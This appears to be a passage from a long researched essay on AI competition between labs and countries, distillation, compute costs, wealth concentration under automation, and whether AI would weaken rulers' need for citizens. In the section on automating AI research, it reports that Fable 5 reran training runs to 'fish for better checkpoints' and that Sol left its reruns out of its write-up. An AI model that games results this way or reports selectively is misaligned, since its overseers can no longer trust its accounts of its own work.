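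A model can lead a capability index without being able to do an employee's job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, not even the two that top its capability index.

### Open-weight models and China

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is one measure of how fast capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then. Amazon's Ergo,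 the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many tests. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The British government's AI Security Institute looked specifically at Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

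| Estimate | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 3.1 months |

Open models appear to lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% used private questions or answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis also changed several of the tasks, so secrecy may explain only part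 of the increase. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one coding test but scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

Trends in how far open models lag are easy to misread, because the lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong open model appears. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the longest lag, 9.8 months, at the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the shortest lag around the release of DeepSeek-R1 one month later.

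Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small country or a university may download the same model as a cloud company but lack the hardware to make much use of it.

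Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, these figures also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the gap is larger. In a November 30 essay, summarised in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he put it at 6 to 12 months and said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei can see unreleased work at his own company, but he was also explaining why it could delay its next model by six weeks.

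Even a 12-month lag would be an improvement for China on some earlier estimates. In February 2024, The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* quoted industry insiders who thought China was at least a year behind and might be falling further back, and one investor who put the gap at two to three years.

### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons leave out models that companies use but do not release. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners", while a US government directive kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox.

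A company can also use a model for its own research before any customer sees it. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. The rule would be unnecessary if such use normally began months after release.

A lead that looks modest can be much larger if the leader keeps its best model secret. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, the models of a developer three months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's can. If the leader also withholds its best model for three months while the follower releases its models immediately, the true lag is six months, and the follower's models can handle tasks less than half as long. Nobody outside the companies knows the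 true lag. Followers may also withhold models, which would make the gap smaller.

### Chips, cloud computing and the cost of entry

Hardware is more concentrated than the models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung came second with about 7%, according to the research firm TrendForce. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips designed by Nvidia provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

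These shares measure different things. TSMC's revenue includes chips for phones, and the cloud figures include ordinary web hosting, so neither measures AI alone. No company dominates at every level. Nvidia depends on TSMC, which depends on ASML, and Google designs its own AI chips.

The gap between countries looks much wider in compute than in models. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15% was in China, though it tracked only a fraction of the world's total. A data centre's location is also an imperfect guide to who uses it. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips.

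The cost of compute also makes the market hard to enter. Suppose a newcomer spends $2 billion to train a model that will stay competitive for four months. To break even, it must earn $500 million a month above its running costs. The incumbent can't recover what it spent on training its own model, so it gains from keeping a customer at any price above running costs. If the incumbent's price cuts halve the newcomer's margin, the newcomer loses $1 billion. A newcomer that foresees this may never start. Sunk costs thus prevent what Baumol called hit-and-run entry, in which a firm enters a market while prices are high and leaves without loss when they fall.

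Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Leading developers have to pay these costs again for each new generation of models, so a company that misses one or two generations can fall behind. Followers can spend less if they are able to copy the leaders' work.

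### How followers catch up

Knowledge spreads between developers most easily through publication. After Meta published the weights of its LLaMA models, 01.AI, an eight-month-old Chinese start-up, used technology from them in a model that topped a ranking of open systems in November 2023. Hiring spreads knowledge that companies don't publish, such as which promising experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for first place.

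Theft could close a gap overnight, because a model is a file that can be copied. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Amodei says the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A thief would still need the chips to run the model and the skill to train the next one, though stolen plans could help. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China.

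Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the method of catching up that most worries US officials. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. The follower pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes a lot of computing power.

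On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

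Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on a coding test suggests that Moonshot does more than imitate, since a model trained only to copy other models' answers would rarely outperform all of them.

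If the US official is right, American companies could slow their Chinese rivals by keeping their best models in-house or detecting customers who harvest outputs. If the Chinese developers' account is closer to the truth, these measures would widen the lag only a little. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

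### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI already does much of the programming at leading companies. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the vast majority of people he met at these companies coded entirely through AI systems. Many also used AI to write tests and check the code.

This speeds up research, but by less than it speeds up programming. If programming takes half of a research project's time and AI makes programming ten times as fast, the whole project takes 55% as long as before. Even instant programming would only halve the time. To speed research up much more, AI would also have to choose good ideas, design experiments and interpret the results.

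*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. It gave each 3,000 hours on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique published in 2026 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

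On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain over a strong existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for that, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

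Epoch also tried newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. They still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper to read. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out a known idea. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar limits in two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both answers.

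The Epoch test covers one technique, on a budget that is tiny by a leading company's standards. It began with models that their makers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. It also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up human researchers, which could matter a good deal before AI can do the whole job.

Faster research widens a lead only if the leader benefits more than its followers do. Moonshot's engineers can also use AI to write code, and much of the best AI is for sale. The leader's advantage comes from whatever its unreleased models add. If a company's internal model doubled the speed of its research while rivals had only an older version, the company could extend its lead even if AI was still poor at inventing new techniques on its own.

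### Two giants or a crowded race?

In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI coding agents have brought in huge revenue and left Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead, while Meta and xAI seem unable to keep up. Before changing his mind in 2026, Smith had wondered whether AI would become a vital business with thin profits, like airlines or solar power. Another economist, Jason Furman, had called the leading edge of the industry "fiercely competitive".

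Smith expects computer security to strengthen the two leaders. If criminals use a very capable model to attack a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself. A slightly worse but much cheaper model may be no use, so the bank will pay almost any price for the best. He expects the same in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising, where a model's value depends on what the opponent is using. A developer with even a three-month lead could earn large profits in these fields.

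Much other work has no opponent to beat, so a model only needs to be good enough, as when a firm summarises its invoices. Once an open model can do the job, any cloud company can sell it. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for one of its open models, and another provider offered the same model for $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. On Artificial Analysis's tests, a task cost $0.04 on average with DeepSeek's most capable model and $2.75 with Fable.

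Since Smith wrote, Google has briefly led the Intelligence Index and Meta has a model in fourth place on Arena, which is evidence against a market of only two serious developers. But revenue has shifted more slowly than the rankings. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed models took 96% of revenue between May and September 2025, while eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open. This comparison is loose because the periods differ.

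Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that open models make a task cheap once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable, so the open ones remain in "a state of perpetual catch-up". The leading developers could then stay profitable for years even if they lost each particular advantage within months. Smith concedes that followers may catch the leaders and drive down their margins if progress slows.

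For now, the leaders seem able to displace one another, while newcomers without billions of dollars can compete mainly by copying or specialising. A market with three or four strong rivals could stay contestable in Baumol's sense, but that would do little to reassure a country that had none of them.

### Signs that followers are falling behind

The lag on private tests is worth tracking with each major open release, alongside the economic indicators Sytsma recommends. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models and its successor was 64 days behind. Several longer lags in a row would be a warning. A steady lag would also be a warning if progress sped up, because the same number of months would then mean a larger gap in capability.

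If one company stayed in first place through several rounds of releases by its rivals, and won on nearly every test, its lead would look less like lucky launch timing.

For research itself, Epoch AI plans to repeat its invention test. It has also made a first attempt at a taxonomy of AI research, listing over sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. Rising scores would show that AI was taking over more of the work. To tell whether only the leading developer was benefiting, outsiders would need the same scores for its unreleased models and the dates its researchers began using them.

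Restrictions on access to American models will test how much Chinese developers depend on copying them. If American companies close off their strongest models and Chinese developers keep pace anyway, copying was less important than the US government believes. If the lag starts to grow a few months later, Chinese developers had been relying on those models to catch up.

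## Whether wealth would keep concentrating once machines replace labour

Even if AI developers keep overtaking one another, their owners may stay the same. An investor with shares in Google, OpenAI and Anthropic loses little when one of them overtakes another. Great wealth can also pay for chips, newspapers and election campaigns, so it matters whether the largest fortunes tend to grow faster than the rest.

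In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate. He said the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it, so inequality grows until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Many economists think he misread the past. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel agree with those critics in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, but they expect AI to make his argument true in the future.

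### Why concentration has partly corrected itself

Capital is everything used in production except labour, such as a barber's scissors or a factory. Suppose a workshop has ten carpenters and eight saws. Two more saws raise output a good deal, but another ten add little, because no carpenter is free to use them. As the rich save and buy more machines, each extra machine earns less and the workers who can operate them become more valuable, so the return on the owners' wealth falls and wages rise.

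The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms increase the number of machines per worker by σ%. Capital and labour are gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. When the number of machines per worker grows by a factor m, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income changes by the factor

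m^(1 − 1/σ).

Suppose owners receive 40% of income and the number of machines per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, the return on a machine relative to wages falls by three quarters, and the owners' share of income drops to 25%. If σ is 2, the relative return falls by only about 30%, and the owners' share rises to about 49%.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. In rich countries, the share of income going to owners of capital also stayed between about 20% and 40% for a very long time, while the stock of machines grew enormously. That would be an odd coincidence if capital and labour were gross substitutes, because the owners' share would then tend to rise as machines accumulated.

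### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every product, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages. But new machines would no longer need workers to run them, so the return on machines would not fall as their number grew, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%.

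Differences in saving then compound into much larger differences in wealth. Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return and the other 50%, so their fortunes grow at 9% and 5%. After a century the first owns $5.5 billion and the second about $130 million, a ratio of (1.09/1.05)^100, or about 42. The thriftier owner spends less than the other for the first 43 years and more after that.

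At a return of 30%, which is conceivable if robots build robots, the ratio after a century would be about 20,000. While machines needed workers, heavy saving by many owners would have lowered the return and slowed the ratio's growth.

A yearly tax of about 4.4% on the faster saver's wealth would make both fortunes grow at the same rate. It would reduce his return from 10% to 5.6%, and reinvesting 90% of that gives growth of 5%. At a 30% return, the tax would have to be 13.3%. The tax would stop the gap from widening but would not narrow it. If a government introduced it after the first century, one fortune would remain 42 times the size of the other.

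Even people who save equally could end up with unequal wealth if their investments earn different returns. Large investors can afford to investigate private companies that small savers cannot buy into, and private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The richest 1% of American households already own 54% of all household-held public shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which is not used in automated production.

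Trammell has since become less worried about access to investments. In a conversation Patel published in June 2026, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy would get easier for ordinary people. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long, which Anthropic did in November.

Full automation would also remove the usual ways of catching up. Someone without money can become rich today by founding a company, because investors need the founder's ideas and work. If an AI system founded the company instead, its owner would collect the founder's reward. A family that squandered its fortune could rarely recover. Poor countries have grown quickly by giving underused workers imported machines and methods, but this would stop working once the machines needed no workers. Some could sell oil or minerals instead, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

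### Could returns stay high forever?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It could climb from 30% to 70% and stop there. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, wages become negligible only if capital accumulates without limit. That requires the return on one more machine to always exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% a year.

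AI hardware could lose about 30% of its value each year because better chips soon make it obsolete. A machine that costs $100,000 would then have to bring in $33,000 a year, however many such machines already existed. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also raises the income each machine must earn.

A robot that could build a copy of itself every year would easily clear the hurdle until land or energy ran short. A shortage would lower the return on robots, but it would not restore the old correction, because the gains would go to landowners rather than workers. Albrecht's model also reduces inequality to the split between wages and capital income, so it does not show who ends up owning the capital. Still, if workers kept 30% of income, people born without capital could acquire some by saving part of their pay.

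Albrecht also doubts that taxing capital would help workers during the transition. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, firms can only pay for machines that return at least 8%. They therefore install fewer machines, and their workers produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing.

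This is a good reason to expect some of the tax to fall on wages, but a tax could still narrow the gap between the two savers. The government could also give the revenue to workers. Once machines did nearly everything, the main drawback would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, replies that people want things from other people. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did. Machines took over the farm work, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had foreseen. Thompson expects human art, company and conversation to keep their value because humans provide them.

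Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described evidence for this in the conversation with Trammell and Patel. He and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print stayed the same. So buyers value a human maker, but a good part of that value seems to depend on rarity.

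Wages would keep a large share of income only if spending on human work grew about as fast as spending on everything machines make. Trammell expects spending on machine-made goods to grow faster, because people will keep finding new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past who predicts that, once people have all the yurts and yoghurt they want, they will spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead bought countless new kinds of goods, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell accepts, however, that people might tire of machine-made goods fast enough for wages to keep a large share.

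Even then, a few people might never have enough, because they want to settle other planets or simply to own more. They would save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth, so the economy would produce what they wanted. Imas answered that great industrialists have tended to spend their fortunes in the end, often on libraries, which Patel attributed to their mortality.

Goldstein and Salib give another reason why people might still earn wages. If there is more valuable work than AI can do, a person who does a routine job frees a machine for that work, and an employer can pay the person up to what the machine would earn from it. Human wages could then rise as AI improved. But if people and machines competed for the same scarce land or energy, wages might no longer cover the cost of living. People might also be too slow for production lines designed for machines.

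Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had all they wanted. It might not matter for people's comfort, but those who depended on the owners' generosity would be like the slaves with a kind master in Pettit's example. They would be treated well but could do little if the kindness stopped.

### Would property rights survive?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts as basic maths that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he doubts the assumptions. They require people to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it while AI systems outthink them. They also require courts to respect property claims of any size, including claims to whole galaxies.

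If AI systems could own property, those instructed to maximise their returns would save faster than anyone else, and the human share of wealth would shrink. Without property rights, AI systems would have trouble doing business. Mowshowitz adds that the powerful have often confiscated the property of rich groups that could not defend it.

This makes it much less likely that today's shareholders and their heirs would end up owning everything. But it gives no reason to expect wealth to spread more widely. If a government or a group of AI systems could cancel everyone else's claims, it would hold unchallengeable power instead of the shareholders.

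### Marx, Standard Oil and U.S. Steel

Goldstein and Salib think such forecasts repeat Karl Marx's mistake of expecting concentration to continue. Marx saw employers forcing down wages and predicted a crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his time, and inequality is lower. Goldstein and Salib attribute this to markets as well as democratic governments. They argue that someone who owns most of a resource does not control new ideas about how to use it, and that if the owner hoards it, the high price encourages others to invent substitutes.

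Their examples are Standard Oil and U.S. Steel. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. By its break-up in 1911, its share had fallen to roughly two-thirds, partly because new companies were exploiting oilfields in Texas. U.S. Steel made about two-thirds of the country's steel when it began in 1901. The Supreme Court refused to break it up in 1920, but competitors had already reduced its share to about half.

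Some of the forces behind these changes depended on scarce labour. Wages rose after Marx largely because machines made workers more productive and employers had to compete for them. Full automation would remove that correction. Rivals also needed experienced people. Joseph Cullinan had worked for Standard Oil before he founded the Texas Company, later Texaco. Charles Schwab, the first president of U.S. Steel, left and built Bethlehem Steel into its largest competitor. A company that owned its AI managers would not have to worry about them leaving to build a competitor.

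Finding new oilfields and substitutes did not depend on labour being scarce, and AI might make it easier. Markets could therefore keep replacing leading firms after full automation, if challengers had good enough AI of their own. Marx's critics can also point out that voters taxed the rich and built welfare states, though these voters were workers whom the economy needed.

An owner can also stay rich after their company falls. The break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer, because he kept his shares in the successor companies and their price rose. Patel suggests that Rockefeller's heirs might be trillionaires today if they had been able to invest in the whole economy, but index funds did not exist then. An investor who owns part of every firm can stay rich however many dominant firms fall. The two companies are therefore good evidence that markets can displace a dominant firm, but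 not that they can break up a fortune.

### What the labour share shows so far

Workers' share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It was as high as 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell from a peak of about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*).

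These figures are weak evidence for Trammell and Patel's argument, because most of the fall happened before modern AI. Economists also blame imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very profitable firms with few employees. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites economist Gregory Daco's view that even recent productivity gains predate AI. AI may still have begun to contribute. Economist Loukas Karabarbounis told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that AI can do some of the tasks of highly paid workers, who may then have to accept lower-paid jobs.

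Part of the fall in labour's share of income comes from how statisticians measure it. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive their pay as business profits, which the broader measure does not count as labour income. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* notes that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out equipment, so not everything that workers lose goes to owners. Imas mentioned research that found no decline under constant accounting rules. But Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* that a clear downward trend remains after adjustment, though AI has displaced relatively few workers so far.

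A falling labour share would be consistent with both the plateau that Albrecht considers possible and the slide towards zero that Trammell and Patel expect. Data on individual products could show sooner which is happening. For American computers and electronics, Trammell says, owners have steadily received about half of the income earned along the whole supply chain, including the making of the machines that make the machines. If that figure approached 100% for some product, people would no longer be needed anywhere in its production.

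## Whether rulers would still need the people they rule

People who lost their wages to machines could still vote to tax the machines' owners, but this would protect them only while governments held honest elections and obeyed the results. According to one influential theory, elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared a revolution. If the theory is right, AI could remove that fear, and with it the elites' reason to accept democracy, even while every democratic law was still in force.

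### When revolt is worth the cost

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) describes a society in which a rich elite governs and the poor can threaten to overthrow it. Acemoglu and Robinson later expanded the theory into a book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. Acemoglu's MIT lecture *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019) uses a version simple enough to solve by hand.

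The elite receives a share θ of national income, and everyone else divides the remaining 1 − θ. In this version a revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. The citizens then divide what is left, 1 − μ. Revolt pays if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as

θ > μ.

Citizens gain from a revolt if the elite takes a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. Suppose the elite takes half. If a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy, citizens would end up with 70% of the original income instead of 50%, so the elite has to worry about revolt. If it would destroy 90%, citizens would be left with only 10%, so they will put up with almost anything. The elite can then stay in power without sharing its income, extending the vote or even paying for repression.

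AI policing could move a country from the first situation to the second. Software that reads messages and recognises faces might identify a protest's organisers before a crowd gathers. This would reduce a revolt's chance of success more than it increased the damage, but the effect on the citizens' decision is similar. If failed rebels end up with nothing and a successful revolt destroys 0.3 of the economy, the citizens need at least a 71% chance of winning (0.5 divided by 0.7). A one-in-seven chance would deter them as much as a revolt that was certain to succeed but would destroy 0.9 of the economy.

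Automation could also make people more desperate. If the owners of machines took 95% of income, citizens would have only 5%. Even a revolt that destroyed 90% of the economy would double citizens' income if they took the remaining 10%. An elite that rich would be safe only if revolt were close to impossible, and it would have more reason to prevent one. Acemoglu finds that greater inequality makes elites more willing to pay for repression because they have more to lose once the poor can vote on taxes.

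### Why a promise is not enough

An elite that fears a revolt could offer people money and keep its power. But while people can organise a revolt during a recession or after a lost war, they may be unable to a few years later, and the elite can then withdraw its concessions.

Suppose that revolt can succeed only in half of all years, chosen at random, and would destroy 30% of the economy. Both sides value each year at 90% of the one before. In a year when revolt can succeed, the elite offers to raise the citizens' share of the economy from 50% to 75%, but everyone knows that it will return to 50% whenever the threat passes. Averaged over the future, the offer is worth about 64% a year. The citizens reject it because revolt would give them the 70% of the economy that would survive. If they have the vote, they keep the legal power to set taxes after the threat passes, so they can secure 75%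 in safe years too and have no reason to revolt.

The elite could also use force. If repression always worked, the elite in this example would prefer it to democracy unless it cost about 90% of their income in every dangerous year. Few campaigns of repression are that expensive. The risk of failure has probably made repression a poor choice in practice. When it fails, the reason is often that soldiers refuse to shoot people much like themselves. Machines that never refused orders would make repression both more reliable and cheaper.

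History gives the theory some support. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Their rulers may have concluded that they could face revolutions too. But the spread of ideas across borders could also explain the reforms, and Acemoglu describes other reasons elites might have extended the vote. Some economists think elites did so because they wanted the state to educate their workers, a motive that automation would also undermine. Others think elites wanted to escape a costly system of buying support with favours, a motive that would not depend on anyone's labour.

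In his basic model, Acemoglu assumes that the vote can't be taken away once it is granted, though he says that legal power may or may not be enough by itself. In their 2001 article, he and Robinson allow for coups by elites seeking to escape redistribution, and they conclude that very unequal societies may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Until now, each return to democracy has depended on people who could still rebel.

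### The winning coalition

A ruler also has to satisfy people who could remove him without a revolution, such as generals and party bosses. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues published in full in 2003, is about these people. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs in order to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition is roughly half the voters, and in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

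The size of the coalition a leader depends on affects how he spends money. For example, the leader of a country of 10 million people might have $100 million, which he could give to his supporters or spend on a water system worth $50 to every inhabitant. If he depends on 1,000 people, he can give each of them $100,000, and none of them would prefer the water system. If he depends on 5 million, the same money comes to only $20 each, so even a selfish leader does better to build the water system.

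Small coalitions are also more obedient if the leader can easily replace their members. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008), Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein. Six days after he became president of Iraq in July 1979, he called the leading officials together, announced that he had discovered a plot and named 68 of them as plotters, one by one. Guards led them out, and 22 were later executed. The officials who remained cheered him. Leaders generally want a smaller coalition, because it costs less to keep loyal.

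Saddam still needed enough people to run an army and a secret police. If AI systems did the work of generals, police chiefs and tax inspectors, a leader could do without most of them, and the coalition the leader depends on might shrink to whoever controlled the systems. Goldstein and Salib apply selectorate theory to the far future and see no obvious reason why democratic leaders would lose their incentive to provide public goods. They are right if the coalition stays large. But a constitution only sets how many votes a leader needs, and the real coalition may be smaller if the leader can ignore the count.

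The evidence for selectorate theory is mixed. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) found that the statistical method used to support the theory attributed effects to coalition size that it shared with democracy in general. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy directly, most of the main findings disappeared, and larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) supports the theory with a comparison of districts within one country. Districts with small winning coalitions received more maize vouchers and roads, while those with large ones had better access to health care and electricity. The dispute is mostly about whether coalition size matters separately from the rest of democracy, but a ruler who no longer needed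 people could dispense with both the large coalition and the rest of democracy.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss of influence could happen without a coup or a sudden leap in technology. They think states have served people fairly well mainly because states needed those people. A government that wanted tax revenue had to let people prosper, and one that wanted a capable army and workforce had reason to educate them. Even a dictator needed policemen, who could refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrew him.

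AI could weaken each of these ties for ordinary reasons. A finance ministry would collect more tax from AI companies because they earned more of the country's income. An army would automate because its rivals were doing so. Officials would let AI draft laws because it was faster. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to explain the law and how to change it, and citizens would find the AI's decisions hard to understand or challenge. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can spend their profits lobbying for more of it.

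The closest precedent for rulers who don't need their people's work is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing that work. Its rulers can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar idea, the "intelligence curse", in which every industry comes to resemble oil because owners of capital can produce wealth by renting AI workers.

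People in a rentier state need not be poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services, while allowing their citizens little say in government. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly overstated for the two Gulf monarchies. A state living on AI revenue might be as generous as they have been, and its citizens would have as little power to object if the spending stopped.

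The argument also depends on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. If robots remained poor at police work or repairs, rulers would still need many people, even if AI had taken over most office jobs.

### Would voters keep control?

Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, a majority of voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving, and democratic politicians would compete to satisfy that demand. People who received a large share of the income would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to make what those people wanted.

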